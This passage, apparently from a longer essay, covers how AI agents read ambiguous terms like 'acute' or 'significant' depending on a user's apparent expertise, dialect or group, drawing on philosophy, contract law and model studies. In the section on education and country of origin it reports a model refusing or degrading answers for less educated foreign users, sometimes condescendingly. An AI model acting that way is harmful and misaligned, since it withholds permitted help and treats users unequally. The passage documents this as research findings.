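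Another of their experiments supports the idea that recent text has a strong effect. The models read sentences that used an ambiguous word in one sense, such as "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", and later had to give a word associated with the ambiguous word. ChatGPT's answer matched that sense 53% of the time, compared with 38% when the earlier sentence had used a synonym such as "job" and 33% when there had been no earlier sentence. Vicuna's figures were 32%, 19% and 15%. ChatGPT's answers thus shifted by 20 percentage points after it read one use of a word and by 10 after it learned the user's dialect, though the two tests used different words. A referral letter that uses "acute" in its clinical sense could similarly pull an agent towards that sense, even if the principal who pasted it in has never worked in medicine.

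The researchers also tested the models' own word choice by giving them definitions and asking for the matching word, such as "flat" or "apartment". ChatGPT gave the American word 93% of the time to the American user and 91% of the time to the British user, while Vicuna gave it 88% and 65% of the time. ChatGPT's own vocabulary changed by two percentage points between the users, compared with ten for its interpretation of their words. A model that keeps using American words with a British user may therefore still interpret that user's words differently than an American user's.

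These results show that even early chat models changed the sense they gave a word when they learned something about the user. Both models tested were far less capable than current ones, so the results don't show how large the effect is in a 2026 model.

### When the sense changes what an agent buys

In an imagined example from *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), the choice of sense determines what a shopping agent buys. A user tells the agent, "Please purchase red pants size medium." A British user is asking for underwear and an American is asking for trousers. Colour and size apply to both, so the sentence doesn't help the agent choose, but the rest of the order might. If the user has just asked for a matching belt, trousers become more likely whatever the user's dialect.

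Oh and colleagues tested whether a model can identify the user's dialect from a conversation, but not whether an agent then buys the right garment. They created parallel conversations in nine kinds of English and asked 17 models to name the dialect. The best models were right about 70% of the time. They did much worse on Canadian English, which Claude Opus 4.1 identified correctly in 33% of conversations and labelled American in 31%. Oh and colleagues argue that such mistakes can lead to worse ones later, when the model acts on what the user said.

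In the formula, confusing two kinds of speaker changes the result only if they have different sense priors for the word. Canadians and Americans both usually mean trousers by "pants", so an agent that mistook a Canadian for an American would still buy the right thing. If it mistook a British user for an American, it would buy trousers when the user wanted underwear. Similarly, an agent can mistake a nurse for a doctor and still sort the patients correctly if both mean recent onset by "acute". The accuracy of a model's labels is therefore only a rough guide to how often it will choose the wrong sense.

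The tests on ChatGPT and Vicuna and the conversations in *DialectLLM* varied the user's dialect. Neither study varied the user's profession or expertise and scored which sense a model chose. The ChatGPT and Vicuna tests would be easy to adapt. A researcher could give an agent a list of patients with onset dates and severity scores, ask it to put the acute cases at the top, and change only the user's introduction. "I'm a nurse on the respiratory ward" and "I'm a patient on the respiratory ward" contain almost the same hospital words. If the agent sorted by onset for the nurse and by severity for the patient, the difference would have to come from who was speaking rather than from the presence of medical words.

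## When expertise does not settle what a term means

An agent that sorts by onset for every nurse and by severity for every patient assumes that experts use a term in its field sense and novices use it in its everyday sense. The invented sense priors for "acute" included exceptions to this rule, since 10% of clinicians meant severe and 20% of everyone else meant recent. Those exceptions needn't be random. A receptionist passing on a doctor's instruction may mean recent, and a doctor writing to patients may mean severe. An agent that followed the rule could estimate both people's expertise perfectly and still choose the wrong sense.

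### Novices who rely on experts for a word's meaning

People use many words without knowing exactly what they apply to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of one was the same as his idea of the other. Yet when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

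Putnam explained this by a *division of linguistic labour*. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. Everyone to whom gold matters learns the word, but most rely on the few who can do the test. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. He didn't think all words work this way, and gave "chair" as an exception.

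He used a thought experiment to argue that a speaker's own knowledge doesn't determine what such a word applies to:

1. Suppose that only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones.
2. Imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its pans are molybdenum and the two metals have swapped names. People there call molybdenum "aluminium".
3. Take one person from each planet. Neither knows any metallurgy, and they have exactly the same thoughts about their pans.
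4. When they say "aluminium", the person on Earth is talking about aluminium and the person on Twin Earth is talking about molybdenum.
5. Their thoughts are the same, so the difference must come from somewhere else. Putnam located it in their communities, whose experts apply the word to different metals.

*Deference* is using a term to mean whatever the field's experts mean by it, without knowing its exact definition. It is a problem for the simple rule because people who know little about a subject have the most reason to defer. If Putnam asked an agent to pick out the elms from a council's list of trees, the agent should give him the elms, even though his own idea of an elm fits beeches equally well.

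Tyler Burge extended this kind of argument from words to beliefs in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he is best known for *anti-individualism*, the thesis that most mental states that represent something depend for their nature on more than the individual's own characteristics. His argument compares two situations:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and believes many ordinary things about it. He comes to think that he also has it in his thigh, and says so to his doctor. The doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints.
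2. Now imagine that the man is internally just the same up to that visit, but lives in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In the imagined community, the man has no beliefs about arthritis. What he believes when he uses the word concerns the wider group.
4. The man is the same internally in both situations, and only the people around him differ. What he believes therefore depends partly on how his community uses the word.

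According to course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library, Burge presented the third step as an interpretation of the imagined case. Philosophers have disputed that interpretation. Michael McKinsey questions whether the case shows that beliefs depend on a person's social surroundings. One possible reply is that the man has his own concept of arthritis, which covers the thigh, so what he told the doctor was true. Another is that the community determines what his word refers to, but part of his belief is private and is the same in both communities.

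An agent doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it needs to know what the person wants done, which can differ from what the word means. *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, recounts Burge's example, in which the man gives up his view when he hears the definition, then asks what might be wrong. He defers to the doctor on the word, but his thigh still needs attention. If he had asked an agent to book an appointment "for the arthritis in my thigh", the agent should have found someone to examine his thigh, rather than decide there was nothing to book because the medical definition rules out arthritis there.

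Suppose a visitor asks for the acute cases at the top, and the agent explains that doctors use "acute" for conditions that began recently. The visitor might reply "Then put the recent ones first" or "Oh, I meant the worst ones." Both replies accept the doctors' definition, but only the first asks for the cases to be sorted by how recently they began. Accepting a correction is good evidence that a person defers to experts on what a word means, but it doesn't show which column the person wants to sort by.

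Deference is also less likely with "acute" than with "elm". Putnam treats different senses of a word as different words, such as "rabbit" the animal and "rabbit" the coward, so his argument applies only after the listener has worked out which one the speaker is using. Someone who says "acute" to mean severe may be using the everyday word, which depends on experts no more than "chair" does. They needn't be mistaken about the medical term, as Burge's patient was about "arthritis". A layperson who types "idiopathic" is probably deferring, because that word has no everyday sense.

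### A doctor's word in a layperson's instruction

An agent can look at where a term came from to judge whether a layperson is deferring to an expert's meaning. Suppose a receptionist types "Dr Shah wants the acute cases at the top." The receptionist may well think "acute" means severe, but the list should follow Dr Shah's meaning because Dr Shah asked for it. The agent should therefore estimate the doctor's expertise instead of the receptionist's. If the receptionist had typed "Put the acute cases at the top so I can ring whoever is in most pain", the stated purpose would suggest that "acute" means severe, even if the word had come from a clinical letter.

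Two people with the same knowledge can need different readings of the same request. Suppose two patients each ask an agent to "find a clinic that treats acute back pain", and both believe that "acute" means severe. The first hurt her back last week and took the word from her doctor's referral letter, which says "acute low back pain". The second has had severe pain for nine years and chose the word herself. The first needs a clinic for recent injuries, because her doctor used "acute" in the medical sense of recent. The second needs a service for long-term pain. If the agent passed her word on unchanged, the clinic's staff would probably take it in the medical sense and might turn her away.

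A referral letter can be strong evidence of what a term means, even though it is weak evidence of the principal's own expertise. If the first patient repeats a phrase from the letter, she most likely wants whatever the doctor meant by it.

People also use words they learned from their doctors in their own way. If the same patient later wrote "on my acute days I can't get out of bed", she would be describing how bad the pain was, even though she had learned the word from a clinician. An intact phrase, such as "acute low back pain", is probably better evidence that a patient is deferring to the clinical meaning than a single word in the patient's own sentence.

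### Experts who mean the everyday sense

Experts adjust their vocabulary to their audience. In *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) argued that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what the speaker means. Clark later used "fruit" as an example in *Common ground*. To botanists, a fruit is the ripened ovary of a seed-bearing plant, whether or not it is sweet, fleshy or edible. Two botanists would have to establish which sense they were using, while people outside botany would have to keep to the ordinary one.

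A botanist who asks a shopping agent to order fruit for a meeting doesn't want cucumbers. If she asks an agent to count the fruits in a set of field photographs, the total should include any cucumbers. The agent's estimate of her expertise would be equally high both times.

What a principal means by a term also depends on whom they think they are talking to. A doctor who treats the agent as a colleague may use "acute" in its clinical sense, while one who sees it as a chatbot for the general public may choose words a layperson would understand. The agent can sometimes tell which from the rest of the message. Someone who writes "MI (a heart attack)" is explaining a medical abbreviation to a layperson, so they may also be using a nearby "acute" in its everyday sense.

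But experts can misjudge what their audience knows. Clark describes a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which students at Columbia University estimated how many of their fellow students could name each of 15 public figures from pictures. Their estimates were very accurate overall, correlating at 0.95 with the true numbers. But the roughly half who could name General Alexander Haig thought he would be much easier to identify than the others did. Similarly, a doctor might use a term's clinical sense in a message to people who don't know it, because that sense seems obvious to the doctor. This is a guess, since the study tested how well people recognized faces, not how they interpreted words.

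An expert may also request a document for readers who understand a term differently. Suppose a physiotherapist asks for "a leaflet for patients about acute back pain". The physiotherapist is probably using "acute" in its field sense, to mean pain that began recently, but many patients would take it to mean severe. The agent should therefore write about recent pain and avoid the word "acute" in the leaflet. If the physiotherapist instead pastes in an old leaflet and asks for a summary of its advice on acute pain, the agent needs to work out what the leaflet's writer meant by the word.

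Experts use terms from outside their own field much as anyone else would. A surgeon might tell the agent that manages her clinic's equipment to "write off the old scanner". To an accountant, that means removing the scanner's value from the accounts, and the clinic could keep using it. The surgeon might mean that the scanner is beyond repair and someone should take it away. Her medical knowledge doesn't help the agent decide which she means. If she adds that her accountant told her to do it, she is probably deferring to the accountant on what the term means, just as a patient might defer to her on a medical term.

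### Belonging to a field and knowing it well

In Clark's account, a word has a conventional meaning only within a particular community. He calls a community's word conventions its *communal lexicon*. Some words, such as "quark" in physics, belong to only one lexicon, but most common words belong to many and have different conventional meanings in them.

A person's community shows which lexicon they are likely to use, and their depth of knowledge shows how much of it they know. A first-year nursing student knows far less medicine than a senior consultant, but both have probably learned the clinical sense of "acute". The science professor in Salisbury's anecdote, who thought the word meant severe, was knowledgeable but belonged to a different community.

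How much the depth of a person's expertise matters depends on the term. Clark describes a community's expertise as graded, with central information that nearly every member has and peripheral information that fewer have. The clinical sense of "acute" is presumably central to medicine, so even weak evidence that someone trained as a clinician is useful. For an abbreviation that only liver surgeons use, the agent would need to know the person's speciality and perhaps how long they had practised it.

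Communities also nest. Ophthalmic surgeons are ophthalmologists, who are physicians. An agent can often stop narrowing down a person's expertise at the widest group whose members use the term in the same sense, which for "acute" may be clinicians in general.

An agent can't tell which lexicon to use from a rating of "expert" alone. Clark makes a similar point about personality traits. Knowing that someone is kind or reliable doesn't identify the conventions they share with others, because people have traits to varying degrees and traits don't define communities. Suppose an agent receives the instruction "Remove the bias before you plot these readings." In statistics, bias is a systematic error. In electronics, it is a steady voltage or current that sets how a component operates. If the agent is certain that the principal is an expert in one of the two fields, but thinks each equally likely,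 it assigns each sense a probability of 0.5. It could interpret a novice's instruction with more confidence if it knew that he was a first-year electronics student and that such students mean the electronic sense 80% of the time.

Knowing a person's field may not be enough to tell what they mean by a term, because one person can belong to several communities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses paediatricians as an example of a community defined by shared practices and expertise. A paediatrician who sits on a hospital's planning committee also knows the committee's vocabulary. When she asks for "the acute figures", she could mean children whose illness began recently or the hospital's short-term beds. Even if the agent knows her profession and level of expertise, it still needs to know which role she is in. If she has a budget spreadsheet open, that would suggest she means the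 beds.

### How courts interpret technical terms

Courts face a similar problem when the parties to a contract disagree about what a word means. In the United States, judges often consult the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Under section 202, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, words generally take their prevailing ordinary meaning, and technical terms take their technical meaning "when used in a transaction within their technical field". Neither rule applies if the parties show a different intention.

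Whether the rule gives a term its technical meaning depends on the transaction as well as the word. A botanist's grocery order isn't a botanical transaction, so the rule wouldn't give "fruit" its botanical meaning. According to the official comments, people often misuse technical terms, and a word may have several technical meanings. "Ram", for instance, can mean an animal or a hydraulic machine.

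One of the comments' illustrations concerns a restaurant lease under which the landlord pays for electricity and the tenant pays for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food". In ordinary English, "fuel" wouldn't include electricity. If the local restaurant trade uses the word to include electricity for cooking, a court may adopt that meaning. But if the lease also requires the tenant to install a special meter for any new electric range and pay for the electricity it uses, that clause would show that the parties hadn't adopted the trade's meaning. An agent can likewise start with a word's ordinary meaning, consider its meaning in the principal's field, and then check whether anything in the task rules one of them out.

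Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states enact with small variations, covers this kind of evidence. Kentucky's version, Justia's *Section 355.1-303*, defines a *usage of trade* as a practice followed so regularly in a place, vocation or trade that people are justified in expecting it to be followed in the transaction. The existence of such a usage must be proved as a fact. Maine's version, in the Maine Legislature's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing and Usage of Trade* (2009), makes the usage relevant if the parties work in the trade or know, or should know, about it. Membership of a trade and awareness of its customs are thus separate grounds for applying the trade's meaning, much as Clark's account would suggest.

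Courts have presumed that members of a trade know its general customs. In *Silverstein v. Michau*, a dispute over the word "meters" in orders for a fabric called black voile, the court held that people in a trade are presumed to make their agreements with its general customs in mind. In *Sunset-Sternau Food Co v. American Almond Products Co*, one party objected that it hadn't known the trade's meaning of "regular apricot kernels". The court answered that it could presume this knowledge if the custom was general or well known in the party's own trade.

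#### A newcomer to the chicken trade

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.*, Judge Friendly (1960) wrote, "The issue is, what is chicken?" A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York company in 1957, and the larger birds in the first shipment were older ones suitable for stewing. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young bird for broiling or frying, while the seller said it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality.

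The buyer argued that the poultry trade used "chicken" to mean a young bird. The seller showed that it was new to the trade in 1957, so the court couldn't presume that it knew this usage. The buyer therefore had to prove either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that the usage was so generally known in the community that the court could infer the seller's knowledge. For the court to draw that inference, New York law required a usage so long-standing, well known and universal that the parties must have contracted with it in mind.

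The buyer proved neither. Friendly found no evidence that the seller knew of the alleged usage, and thought the seller had plainly believed the opposite. People in the trade also disagreed. A buyer for a chain of Swiss cooperatives testified that he would "definitely understand a broiler" by "chicken", but in his own dealings he wrote "broiler" for young birds and "fowl" for older ones. The operator of a New Jersey processing plant testified that everything except a goose, a duck or a turkey was a chicken. Even a seller with decades of experience might reasonably have asked which kind of chicken the buyer wanted.

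Other evidence favoured the seller. Department of Agriculture regulations, to which the contract at least indirectly referred, listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young birds of that weight cost 35 to 37 cents, so the seller would have lost money by supplying young ones. The seller's secretary testified that when he asked the man who conveyed the order what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, the man answered "any kind of chickens".

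Friendly dismissed the complaint because the buyer had the burden of proving that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and didn't. He didn't have to decide what the buyer had privately intended.

#### Where an agent's position differs

An agent can borrow the order in which courts weigh evidence of meaning. Under section 203 of the Restatement, the express terms of a contract carry the most weight, followed by how the parties have performed it, their earlier dealings with each other, and the usage of their trade. Evidence about the parties themselves therefore generally outweighs evidence about their trade. Similarly, a principal's own usage should come to outweigh what an agent expects of the profession.

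The law also limits when silence counts as agreement. New York's version of the Code, in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), counts a party's performance of a contract only if the contract involves repeated performance and the other party accepted it knowing what was happening and having a chance to object. By that standard, a principal who never opened the sorted list hasn't accepted the agent's reading of "acute".

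The analogy also fails in other ways. A contract has two parties, often with opposing interests, and a court has to decide which of them bears the loss. In a doubtful case, the court can rule against whoever had the burden of proof. An agent serves one person and usually has no opposing side to rule against. It can also ask what the person means before acting, whereas Friendly had to decide after the birds had reached Europe.

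Courts also give less weight to private intentions than an agent should. Friendly quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes as saying that a contract depends on whether the parties said the same thing, not on whether they meant the same thing. The seller's own understanding of "chicken" mattered only because it matched an objective meaning of the word. An agent, by contrast, is trying to do what its principal meant, even if the word doesn't have that meaning in any dictionary or trade.

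The newcomer to the trade in *Frigaliment* was the seller, which had to fill the order, so it was in the agent's position rather than the principal's. A language model that has read about the poultry trade could hardly claim the same inexperience. If the buyer did want young birds, an agent that acted as the seller did might have a good legal defence, but its principal would still have 75,000 pounds of chicken it didn't want.

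In the cases below, the source of the term is often a better guide to its sense than the speaker's level of expertise.

| Speaker | Source of the term | Likely sense |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist relaying Dr Shah's request for "acute" cases | The doctor | Recent onset |
| Patient repeating "acute low back pain" from a referral letter | The doctor who wrote it | Recent onset |
| Patient describing nine years of pain as "acute" | Everyday speech | Severe |
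| Physiotherapist recording a patient's words, "acute pain" | The patient | Probably severe |
| Botanist ordering "fruit" for a meeting | Everyday speech | Sweet, edible produce |
| Surgeon told by an accountant to "write off" a scanner | The accountant | Remove its value from the accounts |
| Expert in an unknown field mentioning "bias" | Statistics or electronics | Unclear until the agent knows the field |

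## What wrong estimates and stereotypes do to users

Suppose a charity's fundraising manager who has never studied statistics asks an agent to "list the months with a significant rise in donations." She means a large rise. The agent overestimates her expertise and takes her for a statistician, so it uses the statistical meaning, a rise that would be unlikely to appear by chance alone, whatever its size. It lists two months with small, steady rises and leaves out the month when one donor gave a fortune. The list has the heading she expected, so she may well send it to the trustees without noticing the mistake.

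Suppose a statistician asks an agent which rises are significant, and the agent takes her for a layperson. It reads "significant" as "large" and lists the biggest rises without testing them. She is more likely than a layperson to notice the mistake, because she knows what a test result should look like. But if she only skims the list, she may report untested rises as statistically significant.

An agent can overestimate people who paste in a colleague's text, repeat jargon they have just read or falsely claim a profession, and it can underestimate experts who write briefly and plainly. Neither error is likely to be rare, since the models tested so far often picked the wrong level.

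### Misjudged users in 25,033 Copilot conversations

*Speaking the Right Language* looked for replies written above or below the user's level of expertise in a sample of 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant. The conversations took place in June 2024 and covered subjects such as programming, finance and biology. GPT-4 Turbo rated each user's expertise on five levels from the user's messages alone. Then, from Copilot's replies alone, it rated the level of expertise they seemed to be written for. The replies' level was higher than the user's in 57.4% of conversations and lower in 4.23%.

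Those two figures include users whom Copilot could not underestimate, so they make underestimation look rarer than it is for everyone else. GPT-4 Turbo rated 63.9% of users as novices, the lowest level on the scale. Among the other 36.1%, Copilot's replies implied too low a level about 12% of the time.

The figure for overestimation may be too high. The rating prompt describes novices as people who may ask vague or general questions, so an expert who typed a short, general question could be labeled "Novice". A reply at that expert's true level would then count as overestimation. The study also found that Copilot's own expertise exceeded the user's in 80.1% of conversations, but Copilot can know more than a user without misjudging what the user knows.

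Users seemed less satisfied when the replies underestimated them. A language model read each conversation and scored satisfaction from −100 to 100, and scores were lower the further the user's level was above the level the replies implied. The relationship was weak overall and accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. The correlation between underestimation and satisfaction was practically zero (0.02) on simple tasks, which involved remembering or understanding something, and −0.15 on complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something. One plausible reason is that a simple fact is much the same at any level, while a complex task gives a misjudgement more chances to affect the result.

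These results are correlations between two sets of model predictions. Three of the researchers checked the expertise labels on 150 conversations and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. They used three levels of expertise because they found five very hard to tell apart. Nobody asked the users how satisfied they were. A model may rate a user who writes "No, I meant the seasonally adjusted figures" as both more expert and less satisfied, even if Copilot had just made a mistake. A satisfaction score also wouldn't show that the fundraising manager got the wrong list, because the manager is happy with it.

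### Experts who received a false estimate

Researchers have to create misjudgements to find out whether misjudging someone causes harm. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007), in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, did this with human experts. They paired 45 advanced computer science students with 45 psychology and humanities students who had moderately low computer knowledge. Each layperson sent their expert six prepared questions, such as what an FTP server is, and could type follow-up questions.

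A display at the top of the expert's screen showed ratings of the layperson's knowledge on six-point scales. The ratings were accurate for some experts and two points too high or too low for others. The laypeople had no reason to suspect that the experts saw ratings. Before and after the conversation, the laypeople tried to answer the same six questions themselves, for up to 18 points.

| Average per pair | Accurate rating | Rating too high | Rating too low |
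|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms the expert used | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Points the layperson gained | 8.47 | 6.23 | 6.37 |
| Follow-up questions | 1.40 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Questions about something the expert had written | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.87 |

Laypeople whose experts had false ratings of their knowledge learned about a quarter less than the others. The experts wrote explanations of similar length in all three groups, so the harm probably came from what they chose to explain. Overestimated laypeople often had to ask what the expert's words meant. Underestimated laypeople asked more often for information the expert had left out, although that difference could be due to chance.

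Wittwer and colleagues conclude that underestimation harms learning as much as overestimation does. The two groups' learning gains were close, but with only about 15 pairs in each group, a difference of two points could have gone undetected. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that it is safe for an agent to treat everyone as a beginner.

The laypeople in this experiment could ask about an unfamiliar term such as "SSH", but the fundraising manager has no reason to ask about "significant" because she thinks she knows what it means.

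### Education, first language and country of origin

In both of those studies, the misjudgement was about people's knowledge of the subject. Research on group cues has mostly looked at traits that a model might mistake for signs of knowledge, such as schooling or a first language other than English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether such traits change the facts a model gives. They put a short first-person biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. The wording of the questions stayed the same whichever biography came before them.

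GPT-4 wrote some of the biographies from requests for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", with "speaks poor English" added for non-native speakers. Others came from real doctoral students' web pages, with the identifying details changed. In one comparison, the researchers kept the hobbies and other details the same and varied only education and country. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

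| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus was nearly as accurate for the educated Iranian as for a user with no biography, and about four points less accurate for the less educated American. Its accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, so the two traits together had a far larger effect than either alone. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 was less accurate with every biography in this set than with none, and less accurate for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so bias against less educated users can't explain its results.

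The effect also depended on how the biography described the person. For less educated Iranian users, Claude 3 Opus answered 69.3% of the science questions correctly with the first set of biographies and about 80% with a second set. GPT-4's accuracy fell slightly but reliably with the second set, to between 93% and 94%.

Refusals were part of the problem. Over all the experiments, Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.61% of questions asked without a user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those sent to less educated users and under 1% of those sent to highly educated users. In some refusals, the model said it couldn't answer confidently given the background the user had shared, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

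The experiment tested three models from 2024, and its users stated their traits, so the models didn't have to infer them. General education is also different from expertise in a field. Someone who left school at 16 may have spent thirty years repairing the equipment they're asking about. But the refusals are close to the problem an agent faces, because the model treated a person's apparent lack of knowledge as a reason to withhold an answer. A user's expertise can properly affect what the agent takes "significant" to mean, but it shouldn't affect which answer to a science question is correct.

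#### Cues in ordinary conversation

People rarely begin a chat by describing themselves. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots, and placed each one before questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, or give a salary. The researchers then checked whether the answers varied with the identity of the person in the earlier conversation.

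Llama 3's answers differed between Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions. Each model's answers to non-binary users differed from its answers to men on roughly 10% to 20% of questions in each application, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Both models recommended lower salaries to most non-White groups than to White users for the same job and qualifications, although the largest difference was only a little over $400.

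The percentages don't describe ordinary medical or legal questions, because Kearney and colleagues chose question versions that each model was especially unsure about. The title also overstates what the design can show about wording, since some people may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation, and different groups may have discussed different subjects. On legal questions, the two models tended to favour opposite groups, which is hard to explain by a single stereotype that both had learned.

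Dialect has had mixed effects in other research. Kearney and colleagues describe one study in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants who wrote in African American Vernacular English, and another in which the dialect made no significant difference to which universities and places to live they recommended. None of these experiments measured whether a model judged someone to be less expert because of their dialect, gender or ethnicity. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers judged non-native speakers to be less educated, intelligent and competent. A model trained on human writing and ratings could have learned to do the same.

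### The argument for group base rates

Someone might argue that using group cues makes an agent more accurate. If one group contains more experts than another, an agent that disregards this ignores evidence, and its estimates will be worse on average. Bayes' rule applies equally to a base rate for an age group and one for the people who use a particular patient list.

A hypothetical hospital shows that the argument can be correct. Its agent has 1,000 users, half of them over 50. Clinicians make up 60% of the older users and 30% of the younger ones. Each user sends one instruction containing "acute". As before, clinicians mean recent onset 90% of the time and everyone else means it 20% of the time. If the agent ignores age, it should read every "acute" as recent onset, because 51.5% of users mean that. If it uses age, it should still read the word that way for older users but as severe for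 younger ones, because only 41% of the younger users mean recent onset.

| Instructions the agent reads correctly | Ignoring age | Using age | Knowing the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 older clinicians | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| 200 older non-clinicians | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| 150 younger clinicians | 135 | 15 | 135 |
| 350 younger non-clinicians | 70 | 280 | 280 |
| All 1,000 users | 515 | 605 | 845 |

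Using age gives 90 more correct readings, but the agent now misreads younger clinicians nine times in ten instead of one time in ten. The new errors all affect people who don't fit the pattern for their age. A junior doctor in that position has done nothing to mislead the agent and can't change her age.

Ignoring age also puts some users at a disadvantage, since the agent that does so misreads 280 of the 350 younger non-clinicians. If the agent had to choose between the approaches in the first two columns and could learn nothing else, the case for using age would be fairly strong. But it can usually learn more. Knowing each person's profession gives 845 correct readings, and age then adds nothing, provided that older and younger clinicians use the word the same way.

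Weaker evidence can also make age irrelevant to the choice. Suppose a user types a clinical abbreviation that clinicians are 20 times as likely to use as non-clinicians. The probability that "acute" means recent onset becomes 0.88 for an older user and 0.83 for a younger one, so the agent should read the word the same way for both.

The example also uses exact base rates, whereas a language model's estimates about a group come from its training text, not from a count of this hospital's staff. Doctors in that text tend to be certain kinds of people, and some of the text is old or fictional. Even accurate national figures could mislead, because the people who can open a patient list are a selected group. A young woman with access to the prescribing system is far more likely to be a clinician than a young woman picked at random.

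A profession is also a group, but nurses learn the clinical sense of "acute" in their training, so being a nurse helps explain how someone uses the word. Age is evidence of what a person means by "acute" mainly because it is evidence of their profession. An agent that can see signs of the profession has much less reason to guess from age.

### Unequal errors among equally expert people

An agent can treat one group worse without ever using a base rate for that group, if it relies on a signal that works less well for them. Suppose it takes fluent, idiomatic English as a sign of expertise, and so mislabels 10% of experts who are native speakers and 30% of experts who are non-native speakers as novices. Suppose also that experts in both groups mean the field sense of a term 90% of the time. The agent always chooses the field sense for people it labels experts and the everyday sense for people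 it labels novices.

Let $u$ be the share of experts whom the agent labels as novices, and $q$ the share of uses in which an expert means the field sense. The agent misreads an expert it has labelled correctly when that expert means the everyday sense, and an expert it has underestimated when that expert means the field sense:

$$\text{misread} = (1-u)(1-q) + uq$$

The agent misreads 18% of native speakers' uses of the term (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 34% of non-native speakers' uses (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), although both groups know the term equally well and use it in the same way.

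Even an agent with perfect labels would misread 10% of the uses, because experts sometimes mean the everyday sense. Wrong labels therefore add 8 percentage points for native speakers and 24 for non-native speakers. The gap would be smaller for a term that experts used in the field sense only 60% of the time. The agent would then misread 42% of native speakers' uses and 46% of non-native speakers' uses.

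A single accuracy figure would largely hide the difference between native and non-native speakers. If non-native speakers made up a tenth of the experts, the agent would misread 19.6% of all experts' uses of the term, close to the figure for native speakers. The errors are also concentrated on some members of each group. If the labels persist, the agent misreads the same 30% of non-native experts nine times in ten, and the other 70% one time in ten.

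An agent may have good reason to give less weight to a less fluent speaker's exact words, but it is a mistake to apply that doubt to their technical vocabulary. A doctor who trained in Madrid may choose the wrong English preposition and still use "acute" exactly as her British colleagues do.

#### Guesses that the user can't see

When the agent underestimates an expert, she sees only a badly sorted list. She may blame the spreadsheet or her own instruction, because nothing in the list suggests that her English was the cause. To find out, she would have to compare her list with one a colleague got using the same words.

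Asking the model may not help. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which users asked three small open models about food, drinks, hobbies and personal traits. In some, users didn't state their identity but raised topics that matched stereotypes of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers then checked the models' answers and probed their internal activations for signs of a guess about the user.

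In conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. But when the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", none of the three models named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. The inferred race could still affect other answers. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

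This probing result is stronger than the informal experiment on Python expertise described earlier. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions that stated a trait or left it out, so the probes couldn't have learned from the training examples to associate miso soup with a particular answer. But the study covers only age, gender, race and social class. Researchers would need to test separately whether a model holds an estimate of someone's expertise in the same way and leaves it out when asked.

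When users began by stating their gender but then discussed topics stereotypical of a different one, the probe showed that Llama 3.1 assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. If expertise works similarly, a model could underestimate the expertise of a surgeon who states her profession and then asks several beginner's questions about spreadsheets.

### How an early mistake affects the later evidence

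An agent's estimate of a person's expertise affects how it writes, which affects how the person replies. If the agent takes a statistician for a layperson, it will write "big rise" instead of "significant rise". She may well answer in the same plain words, since people adapt to their listeners. Her lack of statistical terms then seems to confirm the agent's estimate. An overestimate can also seem to be confirmed, because a layperson who copies the agent's jargon starts to sound like an expert.

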